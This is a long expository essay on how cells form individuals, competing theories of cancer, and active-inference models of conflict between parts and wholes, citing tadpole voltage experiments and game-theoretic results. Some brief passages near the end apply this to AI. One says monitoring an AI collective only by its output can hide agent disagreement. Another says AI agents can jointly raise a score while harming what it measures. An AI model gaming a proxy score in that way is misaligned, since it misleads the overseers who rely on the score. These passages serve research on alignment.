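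The paper makes three objections to relatedness as a full explanation. Planarians that reproduce by splitting build up genetic differences between their cells but still develop normally. Unrelated partners have also formed new individuals, as happened with mitochondria. Hamilton's rule treats as given who interacts with whom, so it doesn't explain how the bottleneck evolved.

The gap raised in the last objection is real. Mitochondria show that interests can align without relatedness, but a shared reproductive fate is still an evolutionary explanation. Planarians are the most interesting case. For decades, laboratories have kept worms that reproduce only by splitting, and Howe and colleagues say that they seem to function as well as sexual ones. But most of their cells may be nearly identical despite mutations, and worms with too many selfish cells may die out. Researchers would have to track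 cell lineages through many splits to find out.

### Signals and interests

The signalling and evolutionary accounts mostly explain different things. Hamilton's rule explains why selection favours infected cells that kill themselves, but a cell still needs some way to detect the infection. Levin's unmarked signals explain how a cell comes to respond to a neighbour's injury as if it were its own. Cells keep the gap junctions that carry these signals open because, in a clonal body with a separate germline, a mutant that closed them would gain no lasting advantage. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* combines the two accounts. It treats transitions in individuality as a kind of learning but requires the parts' interests to align first.

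The explanations based on shared genes and on signalling conflict when either is treated as sufficient. Watson and Levin argue that signalling, not shared genes, makes a group of cells an individual, and point out that a colony of cloned bacteria is not an organism. This is a good argument against relying on relatedness alone, and it would apply equally to copies of one AI model. But slime mould amoebae exchange signals whenever they gather, and cheats have still spread among them when relatedness was low.

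Watson and Levin also cite chimeras, bodies in which cells from distant species work together. These cells may simply be responding to signals as their ancestors did in clonal bodies, and selection may not yet have had time to favour cheats. Researchers could test this by letting chimeras reproduce by splitting for many generations while keeping their cells electrically coupled. If signals are enough to sustain cooperation, the unrelated lineages should keep sharing the work. If cooperation also depends on common interests, lineages that put more into reproduction and less into the body should gradually take over.

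## Cancer as the loss of collective goals

Evolutionary biologists see a cancer cell as one that has stopped doing its share of the body's work and so leaves more descendants. Levin thinks the change comes from a loss of information. In his account, when a cell's gap junctions close, it no longer receives the signals that direct it towards the body's set points and can respond only to conditions at its own surface. It then returns to the goals of a single cell, which are to feed, divide and move to a better place.

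### A smaller self

Levin argues that the cell's self shrinks in space and time. An isolated cell can no longer measure or influence distant events, so the rest of the body becomes its environment, which it exploits as any living thing would. Healthy cells together maintain organs for decades, often far longer than any one of them lives. A tumour may kill its host, and therefore itself, within a year, but an isolated cell has no way to register that outcome.

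On this view, a cancer cell has a smaller self than a healthy cell but is no more selfish. The self can also be of intermediate size. A teratoma is a tumour that can contain teeth, hair, skin and muscle, so its cells are organised into tissues but not into a body. Lyons and colleagues repeated this account in 2026, describing cancer as primarily a disorder of the information that guides the body's form.

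If cancer is a loss of collective goals, disrupting communication between cells should produce it even when their DNA is undamaged, and restoring communication should suppress it even in cells with dangerous mutations.

### Four other accounts

The standard account is the somatic mutation theory. *A novel pathogenic classification of cancers* describes it as the view that mutations alter the control of division in one cell, which the biologist Robert Weinberg called the "renegade cell", and that the tumour consists of this cell's descendants. Usually several mutations have to accumulate, and natural selection among cells makes this much more likely. Suppose a mutation lets a lineage leave 10% more descendants than its neighbours each time a tissue replaces its cells. If the lineage starts as one cell in a tissue of 10,000, it will make up half the tissue after about 97 rounds. The next mutation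 could then occur in any of 5,000 cells that already carry the first, instead of in only one.

A second account, given in *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015), treats cancer as cheating, which means taking the benefits of a cooperating group without bearing the costs. *Principles of cooperation across systems*, by Athena Aktipis, lists five kinds of cooperation involved: healthy cells limit their division, die when they should, divide the body's labour, share resources and maintain the environment around them. A cancer cell may cheat on any of these, for example by using more than its share of nutrients or surviving damage that should have killed it. This account is compatible with the mutation theory, since mutations can produce cheats, and it also explains why bodies have evolved ways to stop them.

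In 1999, Carlos Sonnenschein and Ana Soto proposed a sharper alternative to the mutation theory, the tissue organisation field theory (*The “Selfish Cell”*). The mutation theory assumes that cells divide only when stimulated, whereas Sonnenschein and Soto assume that cells divide and move unless restrained. *Over a century of cancer research* explains that, under their theory, cancer begins when an organ's working cells and the supporting tissue around them interact abnormally for a long time, and mutations are a by-product. *Characterizing causality in cancer* adds that changes within the growing tumour disrupt the tissue further.

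The physician David Smithers had made a similar point decades earlier. *Cancer research and the mainstream of biology* quotes his comparison of cancer to a traffic jam, which nobody could explain by studying car engines. The comparison is apt but isn't conclusive, since a jam can start with one broken-down car.

The physicist Paul Davies and the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver proposed in 2011 that cancer is a reversion to an ancient genetic programme. Before animals had complex bodies, their ancestors lived as loose colonies of cells. Davies and Lineweaver argue that animals still carry the genes for that way of life, and that cancer appears when the newer genes that regulate the old ones fail. Levin also describes cancer as a reversion, but to single-celled life. The difference matters because cells in a colony cooperate, so a tumour that had reverted to a colony should be partly organised.

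These accounts make different predictions about a mutated cell in healthy tissue and a normal cell in disordered tissue.

| Account | Mutated cell in healthy tissue | Normal cell in disordered tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation and clonal selection | Spreads if the mutation helps it, and may become cancerous after more mutations | Does not become cancerous until it mutates |
| Cheating | Spreads if cheating pays and policing fails | Does not cheat, but weak policing helps any later cheat |
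| Failed tissue organisation | Remains part of the tissue | Can multiply and form a tumour |
| Ancient programme | Stays normal while newer genes keep control | May revert if stress disrupts that control |
| Smaller self | Stays normal while it receives the body's signals | Can become cancerous if those signals fail |

### Mutations in healthy skin and oesophagus

Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues tested the first of these situations by sequencing DNA from normal tissue. In 2015 they reported that about a quarter of the cells in sun-exposed eyelid skin carried driver mutations, which help cancers develop, yet the skin still functioned. In 2018 they found that mutations in the gene NOTCH1 affected between 12% and 80% of cells in the normal oesophagus of middle-aged and elderly donors. These mutations were several times more common there than in cancers of the oesophagus.

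A driver mutation is therefore far from sufficient to cause cancer. According to *Loss of Function of E-Cadherin in Embryonic Stem Cells*, the tissue theory predicts that mutated cells will remain established in a normal tissue until the tissue's organisation becomes abnormal. Martincorena's findings fit this prediction, and also Levin's prediction that cells should behave normally if they still receive the body's signals.

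But the mutated cells' lineages had spread at the expense of their neighbours, as clonal selection predicts. They were cheating in one respect, by occupying more than their share of the tissue, while still doing the tissue's work. The NOTCH1 mutations also show that outcompeting other cells is different from progressing towards cancer. Sequencing cannot show whether electrical signals, chemical signals or the need for further mutations kept these cells from forming tumours.

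*Understanding cancer as a systemic disease through comprehension of neural stemness* points to the reverse problem for the mutation theory, that many cancers have no consistent driver mutations. It still counts mutations among the causes of cancer, but notes that a mutation that drives cancer in one cell type may not do so in another.

Levin cites older evidence that a cell's surroundings can restrain it even after it has become cancerous. Embryos and regenerating limbs, where cells are building new structures, can cause some cancer cells to form normal tissue. This is hard to explain if mutation alone determines how a cell behaves, but it doesn't show which of the many signals in an embryo is responsible.

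### Changing the voltage of tadpole tumours

To test whether voltage is one of those signals, Levin's laboratory injected frog embryos with RNA for human oncogenes, genes that push cells towards cancer. The embryos developed tumour-like growths. The cells in these growths divide more than normal, have enlarged nuclei and are short of oxygen. Immune cells also gather around them.

Chernet and Levin (2013), in *Transmembrane voltage potential is an essential cellular parameter*, found that these growths and the places where they would later appear were depolarised. Adding ion channels or pumps that hyperpolarised the cells significantly reduced the number of tumours. However, depolarisation was an unreliable early warning. Desoyer, Šupe and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer*, give its average sensitivity as 48% and its specificity as 81%, so it missed about half of the tumours and gave a false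 alarm in about a fifth of cases without one.

In *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, Chernet and Levin (2014) then changed the voltage of cells far from the oncogene. In some 16-cell embryos, they injected one cell with the oncogene and a distant cell with RNA for a potassium channel. In other embryos, they added chloride to the water, which hyperpolarises cells that take it up through their own channels, such as CLIC1.

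| Oncogene | Treatment | Embryos | Change in tumour incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xrel3 | Potassium channel in distant cells | 225 | −34.9% |
| Gli1 | Potassium channel in distant cells | 292 | −29.4% |
| KRAS | Extra chloride | 349 | −37.5% |
| KRAS | Extra chloride, second experiment | 372 | −31.5% |
| KRAS | Extra chloride, and more CLIC1 in distant cells | 364 | −44.3% |
| KRAS | Extra chloride, and disabled CLIC1 in distant cells | 336 | No clear reduction |

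The paper's chart gives 39.4% for Xrel3 instead of 34.9%. All these percentages are relative to embryos that received only the oncogene, up to half of which develop tumours. At that rate, a 37.5% reduction would leave about 31 in every 100 embryos with tumours instead of 50. A fluorescent tag showed that the oncogene's protein was still abundant in embryos without tumours, so the treatment did not work by removing it. Chernet and Levin attribute the partial effect to the low doses they had to use to avoid disturbing normal development.

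In *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis* (2016), Chernet, Adams and colleagues also gave the cells with the oncogene a protein that hyperpolarises them under light. Twenty-four hours of light reduced the number of embryos with tumours by 32% with one such protein and 31% with another (p = 0.007 and 0.009). In another experiment, they switched on the light only after tumours had formed, and the tumours disappeared in 31% more embryos than in the group without light (p = 0.003). Three cancer drugs had no such effect at the doses the researchers tried.

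This last result is the best evidence that a change in voltage can reverse the early stages of a tumour. But injected RNA breaks down, so the oncogene's effect may already have been fading, and the tadpoles were only a few days old, so the tumour cells had little time to evolve. One of the two light-sensitive proteins is a channel that hyperpolarises frog embryos only because they live in water with very little salt. The same channel lets sodium into mammalian nerve cells and depolarises them.

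### Voltage without a message from the body

In 2013, Chernet and Levin found evidence that hyperpolarisation's local effect on tumours depends on a protein that carries sodium and butyrate, a small fatty acid, into cells. Butyrate inhibits enzymes called histone deacetylases, which changes gene activity and can slow division. If hyperpolarisation suppresses tumours, it could therefore do so by increasing the amount of butyrate that enters cells. This mechanism is simpler than renewed access to the body's goals, because it doesn't require cells to receive any information about the shape of an organ.

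Chernet and Levin tested four possible mechanisms for the effect at a distance by blocking them one at a time. The clearest result was that disabling one of these enzymes, HDAC1, in distant cells removed the protection. They suspected that bacteria supplied the butyrate. One antibiotic raised tumour incidence by 32.1%, and a mixture of four others raised it by about 26%, but another antibiotic had no significant effect.

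They propose that the bacteria survive poorly on hyperpolarised cells and gather near the oncogene instead, where their butyrate restrains the future tumour. They could not track butyrate in living tadpoles, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, the distant cells affect the tumour by changing where bacteria live, which is not obviously a signal about what the body should look like.

Closing a cell's gap junctions would not always depolarise it either. In the earlier example of two coupled cells, uncoupling depolarises one from −36 to −20 mV but hyperpolarises the other from −44 to −60 mV. To explain why tumours are usually depolarised, Levin also has to explain why the cells that lose contact are mostly like the first, or why they change their own ion channels afterwards.

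### Normal cells that invade

Another tadpole experiment shows how normal cells can behave in disordered tissue. *Beyond Neurons* describes how researchers depolarised a group of "instructor" cells, without using an oncogene, a carcinogen or DNA damage, and genetically normal pigment cells then multiplied and invaded the blood vessels and brain. Depolarising instructor cells in the head was enough to change pigment cells in the tail, and hyperpolarising cells on one side of the body prevented the change on the other side. Levin adds that either all the pigment cells in a tadpole convert or none do, as if they had decided together.

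This is strong evidence against the claim that only mutated cells can behave like cancer, but weaker evidence against the claim that most human cancers begin with mutations, because invasive pigment cells are not yet an evolving tumour.

The result also fits only part of Levin's account. The pigment cells were still responding to a signal from the body, which Chernet and Levin report travels via serotonin, and their uniform response suggests close coordination. Their behaviour was harmful because the signal was wrong. A cell can therefore stop serving the body by losing the body's signals or by following bad ones, and better communication would make the second problem worse.

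### Gap junctions that help tumours

The most direct prediction of Levin's account is that closing gap junctions should promote tumours and opening them should suppress tumours, but his own laboratory found the reverse. In *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015) first checked whether KRAS tumours in frog embryos were isolated from the surrounding tissue. They injected two dyes along with the oncogene, one small enough to pass through gap junctions and one too large. The small dye spread into the surrounding tissue in all five embryos tested, so the tumours were still connected to their hosts.

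They then blocked gap junctions in different parts of the embryo. The share of embryos with tumours fell by 6.6% when they blocked junctions on the tumour's side, by 5.8% when they blocked them throughout, and by 15.8% when they blocked them only on the opposite side. Adding a connexin that forms permanently open junctions raised the share by between 6.4% and 11.4% when they added it on the opposite side or throughout the embryo. It made no significant difference when they added it only on the tumour's side.

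Chernet and colleagues conclude that suppressing tumours may require particular patterns of isolation. This is plausible, since embryos use gap junctions to distinguish cells as well as to unite them. But it changes the theory considerably, because if some cells have to be isolated for the body to stay healthy, isolation cannot be what makes a cell cancerous.

Other evidence also suggests that gap junctions can both suppress and promote cancer. Chernet and colleagues cite mice that lacked one connexin and developed 25 times as many spontaneous liver tumours, and report that most clinically relevant tumour cells make less connexin than normal. They also cite breast cancer and melanoma cells that use connexins to spread. Gap junctions may restrain a cell early on but help its descendants once they are moving through other tissues.

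Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, is the hardest case. In 2015 Matthias Osswald and colleagues reported that human glioblastoma cells implanted in the brains of mice grew long, thin extensions, which linked them through gap junctions into a network. When the researchers damaged the network, the tumour repaired it. The cells had plenty of electrical coupling, and it protected the tumour, as connected cells survived radiotherapy better than unconnected ones.

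Glioblastoma cells also connect to the rest of the brain. Desoyer and colleagues describe how neurons form synapses with them, so that nerve activity depolarises the tumour and speeds its growth. The tumour cells in turn release glutamate, which makes the neurons more excitable. Whether cells adopt the body's goals therefore depends on which signals they exchange and how they respond to them, not just on whether they are connected to an electrical network.

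### Human cells and patients

Human tumours are often depolarised too. *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* gives the resting voltage of normal human breast cells as −60 mV and that of breast cancer cells from patients as −13 mV. Desoyer and colleagues reviewed 26 publications and found that cancer cells typically rest between −10 and −50 mV. Cells that have stopped dividing mostly rest between −50 and −90 mV. Healthy cells also depolarise at certain points when they divide, so depolarisation in tumours may be a sign of frequent division rather than of lost contact with the body.

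Changing the voltage should then help separate cause from effect. Desoyer and colleagues report mixed results from many kinds of human cancer cells.

| Cancer cells | Change in voltage | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Hyperpolarised | Stem-like cells specialised |
| Glioblastoma | Hyperpolarised | Stem-like cells specialised and stopped renewing themselves |
| Breast cancer | Hyperpolarised | Cells became more invasive |
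| Multiple myeloma | Depolarised | Cells stopped dividing |
| Ewing sarcoma | Depolarised | Cells divided less |

The first two results resemble those in tadpoles. The other three show that a more negative voltage does not always make cells behave normally. Cells pass through different voltages as they prepare to divide, so making the voltage more or less negative at the wrong time can stop them from dividing. Ion channels also let in calcium, which affects how cells move.

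Evidence from patients is scarce and comes mainly from tumour-treating fields, rapidly alternating electric fields that doctors use against glioblastoma and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around organs. Researchers still disagree about how these fields work. The fields may disturb membrane voltage, but nobody has shown that they restore a tumour's connection to healthy tissue, so their use is not evidence for Levin's account. Desoyer and colleagues say that most other treatments aimed at voltage have been tested only in laboratory cells and animals such as frogs. Drugs that act on ion channels could also harm the heart and nervous system.

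### Cooperation inside tumours

Many tumours are more organised than we would expect if cancer cells had returned to single-cell goals and each worked only for itself. Desoyer and colleagues describe voltage changes that travel in waves through groups of breast cancer cells and do not occur in non-cancerous breast cells. Levin notes that some biologists regard a tumour as an organ that can take control of other types of cell.

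Aktipis suggests that advanced cancer cells may evolve cooperation again, but for the benefit of their own colony. This would be more likely if cells left uncooperative clusters and stayed in cooperative ones. Clusters whose members release growth factors or attract blood vessels would then do better than others. Some cells might even stop dividing and support relatives that continue to divide, as body cells support the germline. Capp, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*, treat such cooperation as a puzzle because the cells descend from cheaters.

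Relatedness could partly explain why tumour cells cooperate. A tumour that grew from one cell is a clone, apart from its later mutations, so its cells may gain by helping one another for the same reasons that the body's cells do. Davies and Lineweaver's account also predicts cooperation, since the programme they describe belonged to colonies. Levin can account for it by saying that the cells' self has shrunk to the size of the tumour rather than that of a single cell. On that view, cells can lose the body's goals and still share goals with one another, so a highly connected tumour can be both well coordinated and deadly.

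### Reconnection, policing or removal

"Escaping collective goals" means something different in each account. Levin holds that the cell no longer receives the information it needs to pursue the body's goals, so the remedy is to reconnect it. Sonnenschein and Soto hold that the tissue has stopped restraining its cells, so the remedy is to repair the tissue. *Cell plasticity in cancer cell populations* contrasts this approach, which relies on cancer being reversible, with the mutation theory's remedy of killing the cancer cells.

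If cancer is cheating, the cell still receives the body's benefits, and perhaps its signals, but its lineage gains by not responding as other cells do. More communication won't help unless it changes how the cell behaves or whether its lineage benefits from that behaviour. The remedy in that case is policing, for example by helping the immune system recognise cheating cells. Killing cancer cells can also fail, because any that resist the treatment survive and grow into the space left by the others. Davies and Lineweaver would design treatments to exploit what the ancient programme cannot do, rather than attack its very old strengths, such as rapid division.

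These remedies may suit different stages of the same disease. A cell that carries one oncogene and has had no time to evolve might return to normal when its voltage is restored, as some tadpole tumours did. After years of selection, a tumour may contain many lineages that no longer respond to the signals that once restrained them, and opening their gap junctions could supply them with nutrients or protect them from treatment. In glioblastoma, it may be better to cut the connections between tumour cells. Before reconnecting a tumour, a doctor would need to know whether its cells still respond to healthy neighbours as normal cells do.

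## Conflict between the goals of parts and wholes

A cell that receives the body's signals can still act against the body, so reconnecting a cell to those signals helps only if its goals fit the tissue's. Active inference describes both cells and tissues as minimising variational free energy, which seems to be a reason to expect their goals to fit. But each computes its free energy from its own generative model and sensations, so the tissue's free energy may not fall even if every cell in it minimises its own.

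"The tissue's free energy" can mean the sum of the cells' free energies. It can also mean the free energy of the tissue as a single agent with its own model, if the tissue meets the conditions for a collective Markov blanket. Either quantity can rise even when every cell reduces its own free energy as far as it can.

### Why the sum can rise

At a crowded party, guests expect to hear the people they are talking to. When two guests can't hear each other, they talk louder, which helps them but makes the room noisier for everyone else. The others raise their voices in turn, until everyone is shouting and hears less than at the start. Each guest acts to make their sensations match their predictions, but the combined noise makes everyone's predictions fail.

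In symbols, let Fᵢ be the free energy of agent *i*, aᵢ its action and F the sum over all the agents. A small change in the agent's action changes the sum at the rate

∂F/∂aᵢ = ∂Fᵢ/∂aᵢ + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> ∂Fⱼ/∂aᵢ

The first term is the effect on the agent itself, and it is the only one the agent responds to. The second is the effect on everyone else. If the second term has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude, the agent's improvement raises the total.

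A shared model makes such clashes less likely. Friston and colleagues simulated eight cells that share a body plan. When the cells are close to that plan, a cell that moves to its proper place also supplies the signals its neighbours expect, so both terms fall together. A shared model guarantees a common goal, but not that every step leads towards it, and the cells' free energy rose briefly at first. If cells have different models, they may have no common goal, and each can reduce its own errors only as far as the others' behaviour allows.

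### A cell that expects to divide

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cell's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the cell dividing, while the surrounding tissue's model assigns a probability of 0.95 to it not dividing. The cell and the tissue can both observe what the cell does, so free energy equals surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability each model assigned to that outcome.

| The cell | Cell's surprise | Tissue's surprise | Sum |
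|---|---|---|---|
| Divides | 0.105 | 2.996 | 3.101 |
| Stays quiet | 2.303 | 0.051 | 2.354 |

A cell that minimises only its own surprise divides, although the combined surprise of the cell and tissue would be lower if it stayed quiet. If the cell instead minimises its own surprise plus *w* times the tissue's, the total is 0.105 + 2.996*w* for dividing and 2.303 + 0.051*w* for staying quiet. The two totals are equal when *w* is about 0.75. Above that, staying quiet gives the lower total, so the cell doesn't divide.

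This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with *w* in place of relatedness. Staying quiet raises the cell's surprise by 2.20 and lowers the tissue's by 2.94, so the cell stays quiet when 2.94*w* is greater than 2.20. The likeness is only formal, because surprise is not a count of offspring, but it shows a gap in active inference, which doesn't explain why a cell should give the tissue's surprise any weight. In a clonal body, relatedness would supply a reason.

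Minimising the sum does not always favour the whole, either. If a mutation made the cell's model assign a 99% probability to dividing, *w* would have to exceed 1.56 to stop it. The cell would therefore divide even if the tissue's surprise had the same weight as its own. An equally weighted sum favours whichever model is more confident, and a cancer cell's model might be very confident.

Hoey (2021) showed in *Equality and Freedom as Uncertainty in Groups* that groups can reach equilibria under a related arrangement, in which each agent tries to align with both its group and its own model. A different remedy would be to change the cell's own expectations. A cell that expected to stay quiet would do so even with no weight on the tissue. Levin's account of cancer relies on this kind of remedy, since a reconnected cell is supposed to adopt the body's goals as its own.

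### Equilibrium without a common minimum

In game theory, a group of self-interested players is in a Nash equilibrium when no player can do better by changing only their own choice. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to agents that each minimise a free energy, which measures the gap between what an agent believes will happen and what it prefers. The paper contrasts these equilibria with joint minimisation, in which the agents choose together to minimise their combined free energy.

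Another invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Each entry gives the free energy of cell 1, then cell 2.

| | Cell 2 stays quiet | Cell 2 divides |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 stays quiet | 1, 1 | 3, 0.5 |
| Cell 1 divides | 0.5, 3 | 2, 2 |

Each cell has a lower free energy if it divides, whatever the other does. At equilibrium, both therefore divide, for a total free energy of 4, although the total would be lowest, at 2, if both stayed quiet. Hyland and colleagues draw on mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which self-interested choices produce a desired result. A rule that added more than 1 to the free energy of any cell that divided would make staying quiet the better choice in every case, much as policing does in a body.

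Agents can settle into a poor equilibrium even when their interests are not opposed. In the Stag Hunt game, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. If each expects the other to go after a hare, neither gains by waiting for the stag, even though both would prefer to catch the stag together. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, simulated active inference agents playing games with more than one equilibrium, including this one. Each agent minimised its own expected free energy, but this did not necessarily minimise the group's total.

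*A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026) proves that stationary points of a collective free energy correspond to approximate Nash equilibria, for agents with limited rationality and only local information. This does not contradict the previous point, because the collective free energy concerns the probabilities of different coalitions forming and is not the sum of the members' free energies. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it, as when both cells divide.

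*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) extends this framework to the precision of each agent's senses. It includes a theorem that an "effective" collective free energy is stationary when every agent has the precision at which its own influence peaks. Because of how the model links members to the whole, what suits each member also suits the whole, so the theorem doesn't help with members whose goals conflict.

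### Agents that add up to an inference

The tissue's free energy in the second sense requires the group itself to act as an agent with a model. Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, built a case in which something close to this provably happens. Each of their agents is in one of two states, up or down. It sees its neighbours' states but not its own, and assumes that they all reflect one hidden cause, which is also up or down. It infers this cause and then chooses its own state at random, with the probabilities that it has just inferred:

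P(up) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2(ζ + γΔ)])

Here Δ is the number of neighbours that are up minus the number that are down, γ is how much the agent trusts its neighbours, and ζ is its prior leaning towards up. With γ = 0.5 and no prior leaning, an agent with three neighbours up and one down has an 88% probability of going up. If its neighbours are evenly split, the probability is 50%.

Physicists use the same formula to simulate a spin glass, a model of a magnet made of many small magnets that influence one another. A spin glass has a global energy, which is lower when neighbours that trust each other agree. Each agent looks only at its neighbours, but its choices tend to lower the energy of the whole system. If a researcher fixes the states of some agents, the rest together perform a Bayesian inference about which states are likely given the fixed ones, although no single agent represents that problem.

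The match between the two levels, which Heins and colleagues call "very fragile", requires any two agents to trust each other equally. Suppose instead that one agent copies its partner while the partner tries to be different. The second agent switches whenever they match and the first switches whenever they differ, so they never settle. The original system's design rules out this kind of conflict.

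For the match to hold, the agents must also act one at a time. If two agents that copy each other start in opposite states and switch simultaneously, they only swap states. Heins and colleagues show that a group whose members all act at once follows a different global energy from the one that each member's choices seem to lower. The match also fails if the agents have a different generative model, such as one with a separate hidden cause for each neighbour.

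Even when the match holds, the group as a whole infers but does not act on anything. Heins and colleagues point out that this conflicts with a common claim in the literature on nested agents, that systems consist of active inference agents "all the way down". They leave open whether some looser collective inference survives in less tidy systems. Living tissues are such systems, because they operate away from equilibrium and their cells influence one another unequally.

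### Recovering the group's model from its behaviour

In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach. They let a group of agents act, then estimated which generative model would explain the group's behaviour if it were one agent. The agents played a gambling machine with three arms. One arm gave a particular outcome 80% of the time, and the other two each gave it 20% of the time. The agents knew these odds and normally preferred that outcome.

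The researchers built the group's blanket by hand. A sensory agent passed each outcome to between 4 and 100 internal agents, which voted on the next arm, and an active agent turned their votes into the group's choice. They then estimated the group's action precision, which measures how reliably an agent chooses the option it considers best and is zero when the agent chooses at random.

| Internal agents | How votes became a choice | Group's action precision |
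|---|---|---|
| Identical | In proportion to votes | Same as each member's |
| Different action precisions | In proportion to votes | Rose with the members' average, but more slowly |
| Different action precisions | Most votes wins | Much higher, especially in large groups |
| Different preferences | In proportion to votes | Much lower |

The third result follows from the law of large numbers. Suppose 100 agents each vote for the best arm 60% of the time. A group that chooses each arm with probability equal to its share of the votes will choose the best arm about 60% of the time, while a group that chooses the arm with the most votes will almost always choose the best one. A group's behavior therefore depends on the rule that combines its members' votes as well as on the members themselves.

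The fourth result shows conflict between agents. If half of them want the first outcome and the other half want to avoid it, their votes cancel even when every agent votes reliably for what it wants, and the group chooses the best arm only about half the time. An observer who sees only the group's choices could mistake 100 determined agents in disagreement for a single indecisive one. Waade and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, different models can produce the same behaviour. For anyone who monitors an AI collective only by its output, steady but mediocre results might come from either disagreement among the agents or indecision.

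### Understanding others without sharing their goals

Perhaps agents could avoid conflict by understanding one another better. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) tested this in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* with two agents on a ring of 60 positions. The agents had to work out where they were and move to a food source, which one could sense well and the other could barely sense. Each agent had a private target and a shared one, and wanted both equally.

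The researchers varied two abilities, theory of mind and goal alignment. An agent with theory of mind can infer what its partner believes from how the partner moves. Only the agent with weak senses, which had more to learn from its partner, could have this ability. With goal alignment, both agents ignore their private targets. The researchers ran each combination 180 times. The system's free energy was lower the more closely the agents' final positions clustered around the shared target.

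| Abilities | Agent with weak senses | Targets pursued | System's free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Slow and inaccurate | Shared and private about equally | High |
| Theory of mind | Faster | Shared and private about equally | No apparent improvement |
| Goal alignment | Slower than with theory of mind | Mostly shared | Lower |
| Both | Clearly better | Mostly shared | Lowest |

The second row shows a case where helping a part did not help the whole. Theory of mind made the weak agent better at reaching a target, but the system gained nothing because the target was as likely to be private as shared.

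Kaufmann and colleagues say that alignment emerges from the agents' interactions, and they criticise earlier simulations, including Palacios and colleagues' simulation of cells, for building the collective into the agents' expectations. But the researchers themselves use a parameter to switch off their agents' private targets, so the agents do not discover that they should drop them. The researchers concede that this operation "may seem quite artificial", and suggest that selection or learning could set the parameter over longer periods than their simulation covers. The study therefore shows how much a group gains once someone has resolved the conflict, without showing how the agents could resolve it.

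Agents might instead come to share a model by interacting. Waade and colleagues review simulations in which linked agents gradually align their generative models and reach a minimum of free energy. The process does not always succeed, and some simulations produce separate communities, like echo chambers, whose beliefs are hard to change. They also note that models in this field usually keep an agent's preferences fixed. Agents with fixed preferences can come to agree about the world and still prefer different outcomes.

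### When the lowest free energy is a tumour

In the cases so far, the members' choices keep the group from reaching its minimum free energy. *Cancer Niches and Their Kikuchi Free Energy* (Sajid, Convertino and Friston, 2021) describes a case in which the group does reduce its free energy, and the result is cancer. The paper models tissue as a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each either healthy or cancerous. At each step some cells may switch states, and the simulation keeps the changes only if they lower the free energy of the whole grid.

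To calculate this quantity, the researchers add up the free energies of small overlapping clusters and subtract whatever they counted more than once. For example, if cells 1 and 2 form one pair and cells 2 and 3 another, cell 2 is counted twice, so they subtract its free energy once. This method, devised by the physicist Ryoichi Kikuchi, accounts for interactions among groups of neighbours, whereas simpler methods include only average effects.

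In one simulation, a single cancerous cell grows into a tumour because adjacent cancerous cells lower the grid's free energy. In another, the tissue has a low tolerance for cancerous cells and eliminates them. Sajid and colleagues conclude that a tumour's growth can be energy-efficient for the cell population and still harm the organism.

In Levin's account of cancer, a cell drops out of the collective, but in this model the collective itself produces the tumour. The model does not derive the conflict, because its cells have no free energy of their own to minimise, the organism does not appear in it, and the researchers chose the settings that made the tumour grow or disappear. It does show that a falling free energy indicates health only if the quantity includes what the organism needs. Designers of an AI collective face the same difficulty if they measure its success by a single score,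 because the members can all cooperate to improve the score while harming what it was supposed to represent.

The formal results differ in what they do with conflict:

| Work | Treatment of conflict |
|---|---|
| Ruiz-Serra and colleagues | Arises between players that each minimise their own expected free energy |
| Waade and colleagues | Arises when preferences differ, and appears as noise in the group's choices |
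| Kaufmann and colleagues | Arises between private and shared targets, and disappears when the researchers remove the private ones |
| Hyland and colleagues | Becomes measurable as the gap between equilibrium and joint minimum |
| Sajid and colleagues | Lies between the tissue and an organism outside the model |
| Heins and colleagues | Absent by design, because agents trust each other equally |
| Friston and colleagues' eight cells | Absent by design, because all the cells share one model |

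None of them begins with agents that have conflicting goals and ends with those agents forming a larger agent through their own choices.

### A missing theory of agents made of agents

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit regards this gap as a problem for alignment generally. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* argues that the field lacks good mathematics for agents composed of other agents, such as a company and its employees. It compares the situation to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each understood part of the subject but nobody had formalised it.

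Kulveit argues that such a theory would need to treat the parts and the whole as the same type of mathematical object, which rules out theories in which agents vote and the result is merely a contract. These objects should represent intentions. The theory should also be able to describe conflict between levels, including cases in which the whole gains agency while its parts lose it. For example, a company that tries to make its employees more loyal has a goal about the level below it.

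Active inference appeals to Kulveit because it expresses everything as beliefs, at every level. Existing models do this only in part. In Heins and colleagues' system, only the parts are agents. Waade and colleagues use one type of model for both levels, but disagreement among the parts appears in the model of the whole only as imprecision.

The theory would also apply inside a single AI system if training produces parts that pursue different aims, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Kulveit hopes the theory could express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Part-whole alignment does not capture this, since a whole could align perfectly with its parts by suppressing every part that disagreed.

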